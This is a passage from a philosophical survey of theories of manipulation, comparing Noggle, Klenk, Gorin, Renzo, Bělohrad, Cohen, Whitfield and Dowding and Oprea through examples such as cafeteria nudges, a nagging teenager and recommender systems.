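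Whether the cafeteria manager belongs with these people depends on what he thinks about the children's attention. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), Noggle turned to nudges that do more than provide information. Klenk reports that Noggle counts some salience nudges, which work by making something more noticeable, as manipulative, and that he criticizes paternalistic manipulation for failing to draw attention to facts that are "true and relevant" to the decision. The 1996 theory already held that things should stand out only as much as they matter. One manager might think that the children overlook the salad because the crisps are beside the till, and move it to where they will consider it fairly. By his own standards he is correcting their attention, so he does not act manipulatively. Another might arrange the food in exactly the same way, but think that the children know all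 about salad and prefer crisps, and will grab whatever is nearest. His plan requires the position of the food to count for more than it should. Klenk can't describe this undue influence as a side effect, because it is the means by which the plan works.

The rule is hard to apply to cafeterias, though, because placing salad at eye level draws attention to the salad rather than to a reason for eating it, as a sign listing its vitamins would. A child who notices the salad may not think about whether to take it. The first manager clearly avoids manipulating the children only if he expects them to consider the salad once they have seen it. If he knows that they will take it without thinking, he is in much the same position as the second manager.

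Noggle's verdict on the depressed patient depends on how the doctor believes the framing works. If the doctor believes it merely gives the patient enough motivation to do what the patient already judges best, it resembles the therapist's conditioning and is not manipulation. If the doctor believes it makes the treatment feel safer than it is, she is using a faulty emotion to bring about a good decision, and her manipulation is benevolent. Gorin believes that she manipulates her patient in either case. Cohen agrees with him about similar influences, since he counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation will go better. On Noggle's theory, doing this because the insecurities are groundless is not manipulation.

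Noggle's own example is persuasive partly because it involves a therapist, and people who see a therapist have usually asked for help. To remove that feature, we can change the story about Skinner so that he believes he should stand near the front row, where a student with poor hearing can follow him, but keeps drifting away. His students secretly condition him to stay there. They have brought his desires into line with his beliefs, so on Noggle's theory they have not manipulated him, even though they used the same method as in the original prank. Some readers will accept this and say that the students did him a favour. Others will feel that he has the same complaint as before, that his students were training him. For them, whether an influence is manipulative cannot depend only on its direction.

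### Influencers who never consider the ideals

Both cafeteria managers had an opinion about how much attention salad deserves, but most real managers probably don't. Klenk thinks this points to a deeper error in Noggle's theory. People sulk, charm and apply pressure because they badly want something, often without considering whether the other person will believe or feel as she should. In his view, manipulators are distinguished by something they fail to intend, rather than by the intention Noggle looks for.

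Dunstan accepts part of this criticism and tries to repair the theory. He begins with people who have the required intention without recognizing it. Joe tells his wife Karen that her boss is considering her for promotion only because he finds her attractive, and that her friends talk about her behind her back. At the time, Joe would deny manipulating her. Years later, in counselling, he realizes that he was trying to lower her opinion of herself so that he could feel stronger. Dunstan holds that Joe acted manipulatively all along, because a person can have an intention and recognize it only later. This is plausible, but it weakens Noggle's claim that at least the influencer is always in a position to know whether he is acting manipulatively.

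Other people have no such intention, even a buried one. A busy waiter who doesn't know whether the vegetable soup is vegan tells a customer that it is, because he wants to get to the next table. The soup contains butter, but he did not lie, since for all he knew it was vegan. Dunstan compares him with the bullshitter described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who does not care whether what he says is true. To include such people, Dunstan reverses the definition, so that an influencer acts manipulatively unless he intends the target *not* to fall short of the ideals, as the influencer understands them.

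The waiter implies that he knows about the soup, so Noggle could already accuse him of deception on that point. Under the reversed definition, many people who are harder to accuse also count as manipulators. A host who dims the lights to relax his guests, and gives no thought to how relaxed they ought to be, does not intend to protect them from a shortfall, so he too acts manipulatively. Dunstan drops the requirement that a manipulator wish to lead someone astray. That wish distinguished Noggle's manipulator from a merely thoughtless person, so without it Dunstan's theory comes close to Klenk's proposal that manipulation is a kind of negligence.

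## Manipulation as influence that does not track reasons

Klenk's proposal is one of several theories that define manipulation by its relation to the target's reasons. Claudia Mills expressed the idea behind them when she remarked that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". A manipulator who offers a reason asks only whether it will move the other person, not whether it supports the conclusion. Gorin used Mills's remark against the bypassing view.

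Mills concluded that manipulators present bad reasons as good ones. Since people can also manipulate with good reasons, Gorin focuses instead on the manipulator's indifference to whether a reason is good. Klenk builds on this idea, whereas Renzo requires that the manipulator intend the target to respond badly to her reasons.

### Gorin's theory

Gorin began to sketch his own theory in a second 2014 paper, *Towards a Theory of Interpersonal Manipulation*. He restated it in a 2018 chapter on paternalistic manipulation, where he calls manipulation "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

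An influence tracks reasons, roughly, if it would change when the reasons changed. For example, a conscientious doctor would stop recommending an operation if new tests showed it was useless. An influence can fail to track reasons in its aim or in its means. James wants Jacques dead for the inheritance and would want this whatever reasons Jacques had to live, so his aim does not track Jacques's reasons. The aim of the depressed patient's doctor does track reasons, since she wants what the patient has good reason to want. But her means do not, because her framing would push the patient toward the treatment even if it were a bad idea. Gorin counts both James and the doctor as manipulators, so his definition has to cover both kinds of failure.

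The word "deliberately" excludes honest mistakes from the definition. An adviser who relies on a study that later proves faulty has failed to track reasons, but not on purpose. The definition is less clear about people who never consider the target's reasons, since a failure they haven't noticed is not obviously deliberate.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk considers a theory like Gorin's that defines manipulation only by the influencer's aim. On this theory, people manipulate when they do not care whether the change they want is reasonable for the target. Klenk objects that too many people would then count as manipulators. For example, a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine may not care about the goals of everyone who walks past it, yet the poster need not be manipulative. Klenk thinks manipulation depends on how the influencer chooses the means.

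### Klenk's theory and its revisions

In his paper on online manipulation, Klenk gives two conditions, which are jointly necessary and sufficient for acting manipulatively:

- The influencer aims for the target to do, think or feel something, by means of some method.
- The influencer disregards whether this method reveals to the target whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

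Klenk describes a typical manipulator as thinking that he would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed the target's reasons. The manipulator need not think this consciously.

An influencer can meet the second condition even while caring whether the target has reasons. Parents who turn putting on a coat into a game know that their child has a good reason to wear one, but they don't use the game to show the child that reason. Klenk says the same of people who design paternalistic nudges, and he counts both groups as acting manipulatively, though often permissibly.

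A method reveals reasons, in Klenk's sense, if it makes the target more likely to do what her reasons support, and to do it because she recognizes them. Pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons, just as arguments can. A shout of alarm gives someone stepping into the road no time to deliberate, but it reveals an excellent reason to step back. This is why Klenk, like Barnhill, rejects Sunstein's emphasis on reflection and deliberation.

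Klenk first called manipulation careless influence, then negligent influence, and now describes the manipulator's fault as indifference. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), he explains that Iago plots with great care but is negligent about Othello's reasons, since he does not care whether Othello sees any. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he says that "careless" kept suggesting someone lazy, when many manipulators are cunning planners.

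The definition changed along with the name. *Interpersonal Manipulation* replaces the idea of disregard with two conditional statements:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- If the influencer had chosen the method, it would have revealed reasons to the target.

An influencer manipulates if either statement is false. (In one sentence Klenk seems to require both to be false, but that would excuse his own example of a politician who wins votes with good arguments she doesn't care about, because her arguments do reveal reasons.)

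Klenk adds the second statement because of an imaginary case in which the only way to influence the ultra-logical Mr Spock is to send him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so the first statement could never be false and nobody could manipulate him, which Klenk thinks is wrong. But the second statement doesn't help, because anyone who sends Spock a proof satisfies it too. It also creates a new difficulty. A teacher may choose an explanation because she expects it to make things clear, but her student may not be able to follow it. Her method has then revealed nothing, so she counts as a manipulator.

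The politician's case shows that the first statement also needs repair. She uses good arguments because she has found that her voters respond to them. If the arguments had revealed no reasons, they would probably have failed, and she would have tried something else. She therefore passes the test, although Klenk designed it to catch people like her. The test works better if we hold effectiveness fixed and ask whether she would as readily use a method that won just as many votes without revealing any reasons. She would, so she is indifferent to reasons. On this version, someone can also manipulate Spock, if they would gladly have flattered him had flattery worked.

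These counterfactual tests are easy to get backwards. In his paper on online manipulation, Klenk asks whether the designers of the meditation app Headspace would have chosen its reminders if the reminders had not revealed any reasons for being mindful. He says the reminders are manipulative if the answer is no, but by his own explanation, a yes would show manipulation.

The 2024 version instead defines manipulation as influence towards a goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. This is an improvement, because two people can choose the same argument for different purposes. But the politician does, in a sense, choose her arguments to reveal reasons, since that is how she wins votes. Klenk therefore still needs the earlier paper's claim that manipulators never pursue revealing reasons as a final end. If that were the whole test, the marketer with the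 accurate poster would probably count as a manipulator too, since he may inform people only to sell medicine. The more plausible way to distinguish him from the politician is to suppose that he would refuse to use a misleading poster even if it sold more.

### Renzo's theory

Renzo presents his theory in two 2025 papers, *Manipulation and Practical Agency* and *Why Manipulation Is Wrong*. He begins with the target rather than the influencer. The announcement of *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, a talk he gave to the law faculty of the National University of Singapore, outlines his argument. He first works out how autonomous people should ideally exercise their practical agency, their capacity to decide and act for reasons. He then argues that manipulation interferes with this process in a distinctive way. He thinks manipulation can include elements of deception and coercion but is not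 reducible to either.

In the second paper, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo writes that manipulators exploit this agency to make people fall short in responding to their reasons. As with the depressed patient, doing the right thing for the wrong reason counts as falling short. Suppose a man falsely hints that a rich aunt is rewriting her will, so that his brother will visit her. The aunt is lonely, which gives the brother a good reason to go, but he goes for the money. This is manipulation on Renzo's theory, even though the visit is a good thing, because the man's plan depends on his brother responding to the false hint rather than to the aunt's loneliness.

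This theory requires the manipulator to intend the shortfall, so indifference is not enough. On Noggle's account, the manipulator has a similar intention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Noggle thinks his Mistake Account can also be stated in terms of tracking reasons. The boundary between the two families of theories is therefore not sharp.

### An example on which the theories disagree

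Ellen owns a boat with a rotten hull. Repairs would cost more than the boat is worth, so she has good reason to sell it. Ravi wants to buy it for the mooring that comes with it. He shows her an accurate surveyor's report, and after thinking it over she sells him the boat at a fair price.

Suppose Ravi used the report only because Ellen trusts surveyors, and would have used false gossip just as readily. Klenk's theory implies that he acted manipulatively, because he did not care whether his method revealed her reasons. Gorin's theory implies the same. Renzo's theory implies that he did not manipulate her, because she responded well to her reasons and he did not want her to respond badly.

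Suppose instead that Ravi influences people only by showing them real considerations, though he would have tried to get the mooring whatever state the boat was in. Neither Klenk nor Renzo would then call him a manipulator. But his aim still does not track Ellen's reasons, so he counts as a manipulator on Gorin's theory if a failure in the aim is enough for manipulation. That is hard to accept, because most honest buyers are like Ravi. Gorin would do better to say that a self-interested aim makes an influence manipulative only if the influencer is also prepared to let the target's reasons go unheeded.

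Finally, suppose the boat is sound and Ellen loves sailing, so that she has most reason to keep it. Ravi says nothing false. He talks about the cost of winter storage and the hours of varnishing, and steers the conversation away from everything she enjoys about the boat, hoping she will sell it against her interests. This is manipulation on both Renzo's and Gorin's theories. Klenk's second condition, taken literally, does not cover it, because Ravi takes care to reveal real reasons for selling. Klenk could reply that a method reveals reasons only if it helps people do what their reasons support, and that a one-sided list doesn't help Ellen do that. This is a good reply, but it makes his theory depend on what someone's reasons support on balance, not just on whether the influencer has mentioned a genuine one.

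### Which reasons count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that theories of this kind are hard to evaluate until their defenders say which kind of reasons they mean. Someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water has a subjective reason to drink it, given what she believes, and an objective reason not to, given the facts. Moral reasons can also conflict with prudential reasons, which concern a person's own good.

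In an example from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden. Klenk stipulates that ample evidence supports doing so, but the only information Bart will accept supports Trump. Bart also loves donkeys, the emblem of Biden's party, and firmly believes that anyone associated with donkeys belongs in office. Kelly appeals to this belief, and Bart votes for Biden. Klenk uses the case to challenge Noggle's theory, but says he is unsure whether Kelly manipulates Bart.

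Klenk's own theory gives no clear answer either. If only objective reasons count, Kelly acts manipulatively, since his appeal to donkeys reveals no reason and he chose it because it works. If subjective reasons count, Kelly has shown Bart something that is a reason by Bart's own standards. The answer Renzo's theory gives also depends on which reasons count. On the objective reading, Bart votes as he has reason to vote but for a wrong reason, as Kelly planned. On the subjective reading, it is hard to find any shortfall.

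Conflicts between moral and prudential reasons raise a similar problem. A woman might want her brother to refuse a job abroad and stay near their ailing father. She describes the father's loneliness vividly and accurately, but changes the subject whenever the salary comes up. She helps her brother respond to a moral reason while distracting him from a prudential one. If both reasons count, we cannot tell whether he responds to them adequately without deciding how much weight each deserves, and people who agree on all the facts may disagree about the weights.

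This objection is most serious for Renzo, because he defines manipulation partly by what the target's reasons require. Klenk can often avoid it, since an influencer who would use any method that worked disregards reasons of every kind. Renzo could say that the relevant reasons are those the influencer believes the target has. This has some appeal, because people can only intend a shortfall that they recognize as one. But it would bring back the problem of Hanna's sincere cult leader, who thinks his recruits are responding to their reasons perfectly. If Renzo keeps to objective reasons, he has to accept that we sometimes cannot identify manipulation before settling a moral question. The theory would still be useful, because in many cases all the notions of a reason give the same result, as with the man who lies about his aunt's will.

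### How much ordinary influence becomes manipulation

Klenk acknowledges in his paper on online manipulation that his theory seems to make manipulation very common. Sellers, for example, often do not aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them, so a great deal of commerce is manipulative on his definition. Klenk replies that this isn't necessarily a problem, because he does not assume that manipulation is bad.

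The reply answers only part of the objection. It explains why the theory does not condemn a host who dims the lights to relax his guests, but most people would deny that the host is manipulating anyone. If he is, calling someone's conduct manipulative tells us little about it. Klenk has to explain separately why some manipulation is objectionable, and in *Interpersonal Manipulation* he argues that it is wrong when it breaks the norms of a context that calls for persuasion. For example, parents may steer a toddler without giving reasons, but they owe a teenager more explanation.

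Klenk could narrow the definition by adding this idea to it, so that people manipulate only where others can expect them to reveal reasons. The host would then not count as manipulating anyone, because nobody expects reasons from a lamp. Don Fallis has similarly proposed that deception and bullshit require a context in which people expect truthful assertion. Klenk doubts that manipulation needs such a limit, because lovers, parents and joking friends can manipulate each other when nobody expects reasons. The limit would also excuse perfume advertisers, since few viewers expect a perfume advertisement to reveal their reasons for buying perfume. It would be odd if advertisers could escape the charge of manipulation by lowering everyone's expectations.

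A related problem is that Klenk's definition of manipulation may include coercion. He allows this, and coercion would then be manipulation with added force and a loss of agency. He points out that the demarcation problem requires distinguishing the two, but not in any particular way. A robber easily fits the definition if the only relevant reasons are those the victim had before the robber appeared. He wants her wallet, and he is not trying to show her any reason she already had for giving it away.

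But *Interpersonal Manipulation* distinguishes coercion from manipulation because coercers care a great deal about reasons. A threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to comply. If a robber's threat had revealed no such reason, he would have chosen another method, so he passes the first of Klenk's two conditional tests. Whether Klenk's theory counts coercion as manipulation therefore depends on whether reasons that the influencer creates count as reasons he reveals.

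Renzo can distinguish manipulation from coercion more simply. A victim who hands over her wallet to save her life responds well to her reasons, even though the robber had no right to give her that reason. Ordinary coercion therefore does not meet his definition of manipulation, whereas a robber who threatened her with a toy gun would also be tricking her.

### Sound arguments from people who don't care

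Gorin and Klenk both hold that people who care only about an argument's effect can manipulate others even with a sound one. Their cases are hard to judge because the speakers also hide their plans. A case without this complication would be a solar-panel seller who admits that she wants the commission and doesn't care about the climate or her customers' bills, and then gives a sound argument. If anything makes her conduct manipulative, it is that she would have used a bad argument if it had worked better.

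Her readiness matters when customers have to trust her. If she says the panels will last twenty-five years and they cannot check, they are right only because the truth happened to suit her. They run a risk they would not run with a scrupulous seller. But if she sets out the calculation and they can check each step against their own bills, her character makes no difference to whether they should accept the conclusion. Gorin's claim is therefore more plausible for testimony, where people rely on the speaker, than for arguments they can assess themselves.

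Klenk offers another way to soften the claim, by distinguishing manipulative conduct from manipulated behaviour. In his 2022 chapter, he argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. The injustice may be slight. Even a true belief can be manipulated. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello would have believed the truth, but he could still complain about how Iago led him to it.

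This lets us say that the seller acts manipulatively without manipulating her customers. Her indifference may be a fault, but it does not explain why they buy the panels, since the argument would have convinced them no matter who made it. This seems the best verdict on such cases, and it fits the common reaction that something is wrong with the speaker even though the listeners have lost nothing. But it makes the theory less unified, because Klenk's definition of manipulative conduct is morally neutral while his definition of manipulated behaviour is not. Parents who rightly use a game to get a toddler into a coat act manipulatively, but if they do the child no injustice, they have not manipulated the child.

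### Manipulation without intention

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulators must intend to lead anyone astray. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron and Kate Manne think this requirement is too strong. Baron argued in 2014 that manipulation can consist of "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator intends to get the other person to do what he wants, and is reckless about how he does it. He need not be aware of this intention.

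Baron had earlier described manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in trying to influence others, or of doing it in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is failing to step in when one should, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. Baron's description does not distinguish manipulation from other kinds of excess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who keeps pressing rational arguments on a person who has every right to decide alone and has asked him to stop. He is overbearing but does not seem manipulative. Recklessness about means, which he lacks and which is close to Klenk's second condition, is a better candidate for what makes influence manipulative.

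Manne's example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks show her too little attention. As Manne tells the story, the presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

If Joan is merely lonely and generous, rather than manipulative, it is hard to explain why her relatives might dread her presents. If she unconsciously intends to make them feel guilty, all three theories can count her as manipulative, provided that they allow for unconscious intentions. Renzo's theory would then apply if the guilt she wants them to feel is more than their reasons warrant. The theories disagree if she has no such intention, even unconsciously. Renzo's definition then excludes her, and Gorin's probably does too, since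 she does not deliberately do anything to her relatives' reasons. Even Klenk's original definition requires that she aim at some response. It fits her if she gives presents to get more attention, without caring whether they show her relatives any reason to visit.

Children are a more common example. A four-year-old who bursts into tears to get a biscuit may be too young to form an intention about how other people respond to their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it would be counterintuitive if a theory implied that young children, or people with certain personality disorders, could not act manipulatively. This supports Klenk's theory, which requires only that the child want the biscuit and use whatever works. The support is weaker if the child is simply upset and not crying to get something.

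### Recommender systems

Klenk uses recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see next on a website, to argue that manipulation requires no intention. His main example in *Rethinking Manipulation* is the YouTube program that selects the next video, whose function is to keep people watching. It may offer someone an extremist video because the video is likely to hold his attention, and not in order to show him a reason to watch it. Klenk concludes that such influence is manipulative, whatever the designers intended.

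He reaches this conclusion by replacing the influencer's aim with a function. A function explains why an influence is not an accident, even if nobody intended the particular effect. His example is a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. The design has the function of keeping customers, whether or not any employee set out to trap them.

Replacing aims with functions makes the theory more useful for large organizations, where it can be impossible to find anyone who intended a given effect. But it also makes the theory even broader. Background music in a restaurant may function to make people eat faster, and a speed bump functions to slow drivers down. Neither was designed to reveal reasons, though a driver can at least see the bump and decide to slow down because of it. Klenk himself says the theory must avoid classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative and needs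 a fuller account of what revealing reasons involves.

Indifference also differs from an absence of concern. We criticize Iago for not caring about Othello's reasons because he could have cared. A program that ranks videos by expected viewing time cannot care about anything, so its lack of concern is not a fault. In his earlier paper, Klenk suggested that there may be an obstacle in principle to machines influencing people without manipulating them, since most machines could not understand causes, let alone what it is for one thing to be a reason for another. He relied on a 2018 book, and his argument is no longer a good general one, because current language models can set out the reasons for and against a choice in detail. It may still hold for a simple ranking program. But even such a program could rank articles by how well they helped readers understand a decision, and its function would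 then be to reveal reasons, although it understood none of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several alternatives. One could drop every requirement about states of mind, or insist on intention and deny that these systems manipulate anyone. Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, while Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. One could also attribute the manipulation to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it. This last proposal blames people who could have acted differently, and it does not depend on what a program cares about. It works best when the designers could have foreseen the effect. If a system finds a method of influence that no reasonable designer would have expected, the manipulation may not be due to anyone's carelessness.

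Which of these answers is right may not matter much to the person watching the videos. Klenk argues that people can be victims of manipulation whatever the capacities of the thing that influenced them. If Iago had turned out to be a robot, Othello's false belief would have been just as manipulated. On Klenk's account, there must still be an injustice in how the belief came about, so someone who complains about a recommender system has to say what it, or the company that runs it, owed him.

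## Hidden intentions and the test of disclosure

A viewer may know that a website picks videos to keep him watching. When people influence one another, though, the influencer's real aim is the thing the target most often doesn't know. Jones's voters don't know how sceptical he is about Scripture, and Green's don't know which of her policies she cares about. Several philosophers therefore think that concealment plays some part in manipulation, despite open manipulators like Adams. On their views, manipulators can act in plain sight as long as they mislead people about their purposes or would be unwilling to state them.

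### Deception against the target's will

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Robert Goodin calls an influence manipulative if it is both deceptive and "contrary to the putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what they would presumably want. A candidate who invents a scandal to win over her opponent's supporters meets both conditions, because she deceives them and they presumably don't want a made-up story to decide their vote.

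The condition that the influence must go against the target's will matters most for covert corrections. Suppose Maya sleeps badly and wants to cut down on caffeine, and her husband secretly fills the pot with decaffeinated coffee. He deceives her, but he gives her what she wants, so on Goodin's test he does not seem to manipulate her. However, Maya may also want to know what she is drinking. People have wishes about how others influence them as well as about the result, and Goodin's test can give opposite results depending on which wishes we count. If we count wishes about the method, nearly all deception goes against the target's will, so this condition adds very little to the requirement of deception.

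The teenager who openly nags his parent for a phone doesn't meet the first condition. The parent is unwilling, but the teenager deceives nobody. If he is a manipulator, manipulation doesn't require deception.

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, offers a different kind of counterexample. People associate blue with calm, so a company makes its tranquillizers blue, and customers come to believe, falsely, that the blue pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen thinks the company manipulates its customers without deceiving them, because a colour does not express a proposition and so can't be true or false. This example is less convincing than the one about the teenager. People can deceive without expressing a proposition, for example by leaving a light on so that burglars will think someone is at home, and the company similarly uses the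 colour to produce a false belief.

### Intentions that differ from the ones on show

Radim Bělohrad argued in 2019 that all manipulation is deceptive, because "the manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions." Othello knows that Iago is trying to influence what he thinks of Desdemona, but he doesn't know that Iago wants to ruin him. This version improves on the original hiddenness view because it allows the target to be fully aware of the influence. It also suggests that hidden intentions help manipulators because people who mistake an enemy for a friend see no need to examine his advice.

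Cohen replies with several examples of manipulators whose intentions are obvious. In one, from Barnhill, two parents are discussing whether to go camping, a decision they have agreed to make without the children. One of them calls out, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other parent gives in rather than disappoint them. In another example, Dan is too lazy to do a maths problem, so he claims it is too hard for him and says John will solve it in no time. John knows that he is vain about his ability and sees what Dan is doing, but the flattery works anyway.

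Bělohrad has an answer to such cases. He accepts that targets sometimes see through a manipulator, but he thinks the important question is whether the manipulator "can be truly explicit about her intentions". Dan could hardly say, "I'm flattering you because I can't be bothered to do this myself." This turns the requirement into a kind of disclosure test, which depends on what the influencer could say without defeating her purpose rather than on what the target knows.

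Cohen makes two objections to the disclosure test. The first is that describing an influence is different from exerting it. A mother who wants her daughter to feel guilty has to act hurt, and if she only announces that she could, she has not yet done anything manipulative. That is true, but Bělohrad can ask whether she could announce her plan and then carry it out. The second objection is that some manipulation still works after it is announced. Doctors have given patients placebos and told them so, and there is growing evidence that these pills help. But a doctor who explains this and lets the patient decide does not obviously manipulate anyone, so the example shows that an influence can work when it is disclosed without showing that manipulation can.

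The teenager is a better example for Cohen's purposes. He can tell his parent, "I'm going to keep asking until you give in." Saying so may even make the nagging more effective, because the parent would know that waiting won't help.

Bělohrad could still say that open pressure of this kind is coercion. Cohen finds this absurd for mild influences. Drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives, who give doctors a lot of attention. The doctors know why, and the practice still works, but nobody would say that the representatives coerce them. Cohen also points out that people usually have more control over an influence they understand. If an open guilt trip were coercive, the same guilt trip would be even more coercive when the target didn't recognize it, and so it could never be manipulation.

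Cohen also denies that hiding an intention is always deceptive. In his example *Stroke*, Isaac has recovered well from a stroke, but a minor disability makes him feel worthless. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and was about to buy one when she remembered that he used to be proud of his carpentry and has a soft spot for her. She tells him she needs a shelf, and he jumps at the chance to make it. Isaac assumes she came because she needed his help, but her main aim was to make him feel better. Cohen thinks that Nicole manipulates him but doesn't deceive him. On his account, withholding information is deceptive only if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it, and neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives.

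Whether this is deception is debatable, because Nicole not only leaves Isaac ignorant of her purpose but expects him to form a false belief about it, and her plan depends on that belief. But Bělohrad can hold that hidden intentions are essential to manipulation whether or not Nicole deceives Isaac. She hides her main intention, and Cohen agrees that she is a manipulator, so her case fits that part of Bělohrad's view and also shows that a hidden intention can be kind.

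### Deniable intentions and the transparency norm

Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, weakens the requirement. On his definition, manipulators try to make someone want, intend or do something other than what they believe that person wills, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" their intentions. One of his opening examples is a lobbying organization that prints its marketing material to look like a utility bill. Recipients may guess why, but the organization can still say it just chose a plain design.

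Everyday manipulation is often deniable too. A father who says that he and his wife will be sick with worry can insist that he was only being honest about his feelings. But the teenager can't plausibly deny that he wants a phone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on the idea that nagging and peer pressure are manipulation only when the people using them could deny what they are doing. The same problem arises in politics, so Whitfield couldn't avoid it by replying that his subject is politics, not family life. Campaigners who announce that they will ring a legislator's office every five minutes until she changes her vote are nagging her, and they have no wish to deny it.

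Under Whitfield's definition, a covert correction is not manipulation if the influencer sincerely believes that he is helping the target carry out her own will, however deniable his methods are. This holds even if he is wrong about what she wants, because the definition relies on what he takes her will to be.

Gorin's suggestion is more modest. Klenk reports that Gorin describes a transparency norm, which forbids people to hide their intentions from someone they are dealing with when those intentions are relevant to that person's intentions or interests. The restriction to relevant intentions makes sense, since a shopkeeper doesn't need to know why a customer wants a hammer. The norm explains what is wrong in several of Gorin's examples. The man who spends two months earning your trust hides an intention that matters a great deal to you, and so does Green when she plays down her main reason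 for running.

However, the norm can't serve as a definition of manipulation. Adams complies with it, but Gorin uses Adams as an example of a manipulator. It also forbids conduct that isn't manipulative. If a buyer intends to buy a house at almost any price, her intention is highly relevant to the seller, who would ask for more if he knew. But she doesn't manipulate him by keeping quiet about it.

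### Dowding and Oprea's two conditions

Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea (2024) make the influencer's honesty part of a general theory of manipulation in politics and public policy. Dowding's earlier conditions for democratic persuasion, which also required speakers to want to reach the truth together with their listeners, were too strict for a government letter or a campaign speech, so he and Oprea relaxed them. They do not define manipulation directly. They define influence that is *not* manipulative, by two conditions:

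- *Suitable Reasons*: the influencer regards the reasons she offers as reasons for the belief or choice in question, even if she has other reasons against it.
- *Testimonial Honesty*: she intends to give relevant and truthful information, and does not intend to hide information that bears on her intentions.

An influence that meets both conditions is not manipulative, and an influence that fails either one is.

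Suitable reasons don't have to be decisive, or even good. A recovering alcoholic doesn't manipulate anyone by recommending a small local brewery's beer over a large manufacturer's if she thinks it is the morally better choice for people who drink. Someone who argues for a vaccine by saying that none of his vaccinated friends has caught the disease offers weak evidence, but he doesn't manipulate anyone if he finds it convincing. As on Noggle's theory, sincere influence isn't manipulation. People who pass on a false rumour they believe are not manipulators, although whoever invented it has manipulated everyone in the chain. Advisers can also use reasons they don't share, without manipulating, when they act on a client's behalf. A financial adviser who considers fossil fuels the most lucrative investment doesn't manipulate an environmentalist by steering her towards something else.

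Honesty does not require the influencer to mention everything, since too much information can lead people to make worse decisions. Dowding and Oprea suggest that influencers ask themselves what they would want to know if they were making the decision.

Someone can meet one condition and fail the other. A snack company that thinks nutritional value is a good reason to buy a snack, but claims it for a product that has none, fails only the honesty condition. Dowding and Oprea illustrate the opposite failure with Gorin's James. They suppose that he believes his arguments against God's existence but doesn't regard them as a reason for his cousin to die by suicide. The example doesn't isolate that failure, because James also hides that he stands to inherit, which bears on his intentions.

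The teenager is a clearer example. Suppose he thinks a quiet evening is a bad reason to buy a child a phone, but makes sure his parent acts on that reason. He is honest about everything, so he fails only the condition of suitable reasons, which makes him an open manipulator. If he thinks a quiet evening is a good reason, he meets both conditions and manipulates nobody. The theory can therefore count some nagging as manipulation, which Bělohrad's cannot. But this conflicts with Dowding and Oprea's own remark that manipulators always wish to conceal something about their intentions, since the teenager in the first case conceals nothing.

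### Influence through the situation

These conditions apply most easily to what Dowding and Oprea call communicative influence, in which the influencer offers reasons that are evident to the target. In its letters to people with overdue tax, the British tax office added the true statement that nine out of ten taxpayers pay on time, and the payment rate rose by 4.5%. In an Australian experiment, online gamblers who saw a summary of their betting, with their losses in red, reduced the amount they bet by 7.6%. Neither government manipulated anyone if its officials believed the information was true, relevant, and a suitable reason to pay or to bet less.

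Situational influence changes the circumstances of a choice without offering an evident reason. Examples include default options, salad placed at eye level, and trees planted closer together near a bend so that drivers instinctively slow down. Because the influencer gives no explanation, Dowding and Oprea hold that such influence generally fails the honesty condition and is manipulative to some degree. An explanation can change that, as when Singapore's government writes to citizens and permanent residents over 21 about the default that makes them organ donors. Sometimes the arrangement is clearly a recommendation, such as when an online shop has already ticked the box for extra insurance. We then have to ask whether the shop really thinks the insurance is worth buying.

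This makes a great deal of ordinary conduct manipulative, including planting the trees. Klenk's theory has the same difficulty with the host who dims the lights. Dowding and Oprea respond that manipulation comes in degrees and that much of it is trivial. They estimate the degree with a hypothetical disclosure test, in which we imagine what the influencer would say if she were trying to be relevant and truthful. A cafeteria might say, "We put the healthy food at eye level because you are more likely to choose it there, and we want you to eat well." A supermarket might say, "You are more likely to buy what is at eye level, so we rent that shelf to the highest bidder."

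Dowding and Oprea suggest measuring how manipulative an influence is partly by how embarrassed the influencer would be to state their reasons honestly. The cafeteria manager could put hers on a sign, but a party that had redrawn electoral districts to make its own seats safe would not want to announce it. Embarrassment is an unreliable measure, though, because a shameless person may feel none about manipulating others, while a shy person may be embarrassed about something as innocent as arranging flowers. Dowding and Oprea cite a similar objection by Wilkinson to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's publicity principle, which bars governments from adopting policies they would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Wilkinson observes that some governments seem quite comfortable defending very manipulative policies. A better measure would be how far the honestly stated reasons are from reasons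 the influencer considers suitable, which is what embarrassment is supposed to indicate.

### Why disclosure differs from discovery

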